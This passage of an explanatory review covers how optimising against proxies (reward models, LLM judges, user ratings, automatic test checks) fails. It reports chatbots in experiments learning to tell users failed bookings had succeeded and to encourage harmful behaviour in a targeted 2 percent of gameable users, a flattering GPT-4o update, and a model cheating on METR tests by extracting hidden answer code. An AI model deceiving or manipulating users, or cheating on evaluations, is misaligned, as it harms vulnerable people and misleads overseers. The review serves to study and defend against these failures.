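The size of the advantage matters here, whereas best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores. In best-of-n, an overrated answer that wins by a hundredth of a point does as much damage as one that wins by ten points.

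### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true objective. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, and optimised language models against the proxies.

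Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection, the gain in the true score closely followed

gain = d · (a − c · d),

where a and c depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2c) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d · (a − c · log d). Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

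Random error alone would not necessarily produce such a fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in the proxy is then a gain in the true score, however hard one optimises, so the true score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline they observed must come from a different distribution of noise or from another kind of failure. A small group of greatly overrated answers would be enough to cause it, as in the 2 percent example, but Gao and colleagues did not break down their results by type of answer.

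*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length was not the only thing these methods were exploiting.

Aouad and colleagues studied how far developers can optimise with a given amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on the KL divergence, their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

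√min(log M, K).

The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective. For the smallest proxy, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain, and log M explained 99.0 percent. Those data can't distinguish the two, although the results for larger proxies favoured the square root. Under either law, the peak gain grows slowly with more data of the same kind. Under the square-root law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 percent.

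The theory also suggests why a limit that suits most prompts could be too loose for some. The best value of K is about the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 comparisons and 7.6 for 2,000. A developer who sets one limit for all prompts may therefore overoptimise first on languages or topics that are rare in the training data. This is an extrapolation, because Aouad and colleagues report averages over all their test prompts.

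### Judges that cannot choose between answers to the same question

A judge's scores can also correlate with quality without helping to select the best answer. Suppose a judge gives 90 points to every answer to an easy question and 40 to every answer to a hard one. If answers to easy questions are better, the judge's scores will correlate strongly with quality. But best-of-n compares answers to the same question, and this judge scores those equally, so selecting by its scores is no better than choosing at random.

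Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer it scored highest achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over picking at random.

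Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. The judge used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs it could have ranked were tied.

The choice of test answers can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added answers from a deliberately unhelpful system, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between the original answers. Five other judges, tested on 500 prompts, achieved between 19 and 69 percent of the possible improvement. The best of them, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.70 among answers to the same prompt.

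Asking a judge to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, may help. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison captured 61 percent of the possible improvement, up from 21 percent, although 500 of those pairs were very easy because they included a deliberately bad answer. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed computing budget, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. Recalibrating the scores barely improved selection, because a correction that preserves their order doesn't change which answer is chosen.

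Landesberg's reference scores are themselves a proxy for quality, and the study involved no training. Its results are therefore direct evidence about a single round of selection, but only suggestive evidence about the effects of training a model on the same judge's scores.

### Training, selection and prompt search

A developer can raise a proxy score by training the model, selecting among its answers, or searching for a prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares the three methods with an exact calculation for a system that can give only five answers.

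| Answer | Starting share | True quality | Score from proxy A | Score from proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Average quality starts at 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare answers, d and e. In training with a distance penalty, weakening the penalty first raises average quality to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. Best-of-n selection reaches 0.68 at n = 8, then falls towards 0.10 as n grows and it selects answer e more often. Wahi represents prompt search as changes that can shift the answers in only one direction and by a limited amount. Quality ends at 0.60 because these changes can't concentrate the answers on e.

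That restriction does not protect against proxy B, which overrates the most common answer. Prompt search lowers average quality to 0.04, and training and selection also lower it from the start. No method is safest in general, because the damage depends on how easily the method reaches the answers that the proxy overrates.

Wahi also describes a case from a working system. A prompt change that imitated the vocabulary an AI judge favoured raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but it did not change the system's precision in identifying defects.

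### Learning which users reward harmful replies

In the experiments described so far, the proxy overrated the same kinds of answer for everyone. If the proxy is users' own ratings, only some users may overrate a reply. For example, a person who wants an excuse to keep drinking may give a high rating to a chatbot that supplies one, while most people would object.

The formula for penalised training shows how harm to a small group can escape notice. Suppose a chatbot initially gives a harmful reply to 1 percent of vulnerable users and 1 percent of everyone else. For the vulnerable users, who make up 2 percent of the total, the harmful reply scores higher than a good one, with g/β = 6, and for everyone else it scores lower by the same amount. After training, vulnerable users get the harmful reply 80 percent of the time and the others almost never get it, but the overall share of harmful replies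 rises only from 1 to 1.6 percent.

This requires some clue about who is vulnerable. If a harmful reply gains as many points with vulnerable users as it loses with others, it raises the average score only when the user is more than 50 percent likely to be vulnerable. With no clues, that probability is 2 percent, so training would discourage the harmful reply for everyone.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this happens in practice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies as those users would. They then trained the model to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth.

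A user is "gameable" if harmful tactics can win their good rating. When all simulated users were gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then mixed the two kinds of user in conversations about personal problems such as gambling, drinking and violence. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which suggested that gameable users depended on the chatbot and were easily convinced, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice.

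The chatbot could also pick out gameable users by a trait unrelated to vulnerability. In a version with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that a description of a gullible user may make the model more careful at first.

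In another version, the profiles and opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users. When targeting is imperfect, the harmful behaviour also reaches people who would never have rewarded it.

Scores on standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity often did not change after training, including for the model trained with 2 percent gameable users. The test questions probably lacked the cues that trigger the behaviour.

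### Attempts to stop the targeting

Williams and colleagues added examples from two public safety datasets to the training data. Even when these examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could make a developer think the problem was solved.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. They tried several versions of the filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

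In the conversations about personal problems, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful examples. The model still became harmful, even though it trained only on borderline conversations that passed the filter. A filter can classify each conversation correctly and still not prevent training from making the model harmful.

### Replication with other models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the tasks with a different training method and 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and they measured how much more each model exploited these users than the other users. The table shows the rank correlation of this gap with model size and with scores on an existing sycophancy test, where a higher score means a safer model.

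| Task | Correlation with model size | Correlation with safety on the sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems, with the chatbot as a therapist | −0.84 | +0.31 |
| Advice about trying something harmful for the first time | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | −0.57 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy task but more in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice task step by step. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation between model size and exploitation. The correlation came close to the negative one in the therapy task only after they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but also to pick up subtler signs that a user wants approval.

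The sycophancy test predicted exploitation well in the advice task, but most other safety tests did not predict it in any task. With only 11 models, it is hard to know whether the sycophancy test measures something useful or merely tracks model size, since earlier research found that larger models tend to be more sycophantic.

Behaviour before training did not reliably predict behaviour after it either. Three models from the same family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, initially treated both groups of users alike. During training, the 4-billion model came to exploit gameable users more than the two smallest models did, while the 7- and 14-billion models remained much safer. Two 7-billion models without safety training also became highly exploitative in the therapy task, so safety training, rather than size alone, seems to have protected the larger models in that task.

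The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues chose the best and worst conversations from a pool of 160, while Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message. If a harmful reply has a 1 percent chance of appearing, it appears at least once in 80 percent of pools of 160, but in only 5 percent of groups of five. A larger pool therefore makes rare behaviour easier to find and reinforce.

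The new study confirms that targeting can arise in other models and with another training method. It did not test whether targeting arises when only 2 percent of users are gameable. Neither study involved real users, and simulated users match some groups of people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulations matched real participants worst among speakers of African American Vernacular English and among Indian and Kenyan participants. Asking the simulated users to be less polite improved the match for these groups but worsened it for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to target a small group, but not how often this happens in products.

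### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened other signals that limited flattery. Its A/B tests before the launch had looked favourable.

This is good evidence that user ratings can be a poor target, but OpenAI's explanation describes the model's behaviour in general and doesn't compare outcomes for different kinds of users. It therefore can't show whether the update treated vulnerable people differently or harmed them more. Even if the new version flattered everyone equally, the harm could have been greater for someone in a mental health crisis. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign people to the old or new version and compare the results within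 each group, using an outcome other than ratings.

### A test score that fails when the model cheats

A proxy can also fail in one class of runs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR wants to know whether the model can do the work, and its proxy is whether a run passes the task's automatic checks.

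METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends greatly on how METR treats these runs.

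| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

No way of scoring runs in which a model cheats is clearly right. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent without the cheating runs and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating runs is accurate only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is unlikely if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard.

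Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

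METR did not train the model, so its results don't show that optimisation against similar tests caused the cheating. METR notes that instructions and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

### Limits on distance from the starting model

The most common remedy is the KL penalty. Using it assumes that the proxy is reliable near the starting model and gets worse further away. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. It did not raise the true score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

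A KL limit is especially weak against targeting because it averages over users. In the example where 2 percent of users receive harmful replies 80 percent of the time, the average KL divergence is 0.07. If the chatbot gave harmful replies that often to everyone, the divergence would be 3.2. A limit loose enough to allow useful training could easily permit the targeted behaviour.

*Correlated Proxies*, a 2025 paper by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, recommends a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence. If training raises the share of one kind of answer from p to q and changes nothing else, the χ² divergence is (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), which is large if the answer was rare to begin with. Suppose the proxy and the objective have a positive correlation r among the starting model's answers. Then

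gain in Y ≥ (gain in S − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r,

with each gain measured in standard deviations among those answers. For example, let r be 0.9 and let the share of an overrated answer rise from 2 to 73 percent. The χ² divergence is about 26, so the proxy would have to rise by more than 2.2 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement in the objective. The paper reports that penalising χ² prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty in several realistic settings, including language model training.

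The χ² divergence for the targeted chatbot is about 1.3, so this measure is much more sensitive to targeting than KL. But the guarantee still covers only average Y across all users, so it could hold even if the chatbot harms the vulnerable 2 percent, as long as the other 98 percent benefit enough.

### Worst-group objectives and ensembles

A worst-group objective trains a model to improve the score of the group that currently scores lowest. It assumes that developers can identify the groups and that the proxy is valid in each. It can help if a model serves one group badly and the proxy correctly reflects this.

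A worst-group objective does not help if the proxy is too high in the group being harmed. Suppose vulnerable users give harmful replies an average rating of 9, and other users give good replies a 7. Training would then focus on the other users, because their ratings are lower, and would not address the harm. To prevent this, developers would have to measure the true objective in each group, or at least correct each group's proxy before training. None of the experiments described above tested such an objective.

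An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores. This relies on the models making different mistakes. If each of five reward models has a 20 percent chance of overrating a certain kind of answer, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is about 0.03 percent. If they all learned the same error from the same data, that chance is still 20 percent.

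Tests in a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Wahi similarly warns that AI judges on a panel may all favour long answers or familiar phrases, and that repeated optimisation can find these shared weaknesses. Such errors are likely for groups that are rare in all the models' training data.

### Extra labels where the proxy is weak

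Developers can also ask people to label the cases in which the proxy is least reliable, if they can identify those cases. Landesberg tested several ways to decide when to replace a judge's choice with a trusted one. A small gap between the judge's top scores was a poor guide. Direct estimates of uncertainty, such as how much the judge's verdict varied when it judged the same case repeatedly, worked better but captured only 26 percent of the benefit of an ideal allocation. For low-stakes uses, Landesberg considers choosing cases at random a strong alternative.

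A judge's uncertainty can't be used to find answers that it confidently overrates. These answers are easier to find in a sample taken after optimisation. If 2 percent of a system's answers are overrated, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, while 100 answers chosen by best-of-64 contain about 73. Labelling a sample after each increase in optimisation would therefore expose the problem much sooner than labelling more answers from the starting system.

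Detecting targeted harm also requires sampling the users it affects. In the chatbot example, 1,000 random conversations would contain about 16 harmful replies after training, compared with 10 before it, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A sample of 20 conversations with vulnerable users would also contain about 16. But developers have to know which users to sample, and in Williams and colleagues' experiment the only clue could be a user's favourite colour.
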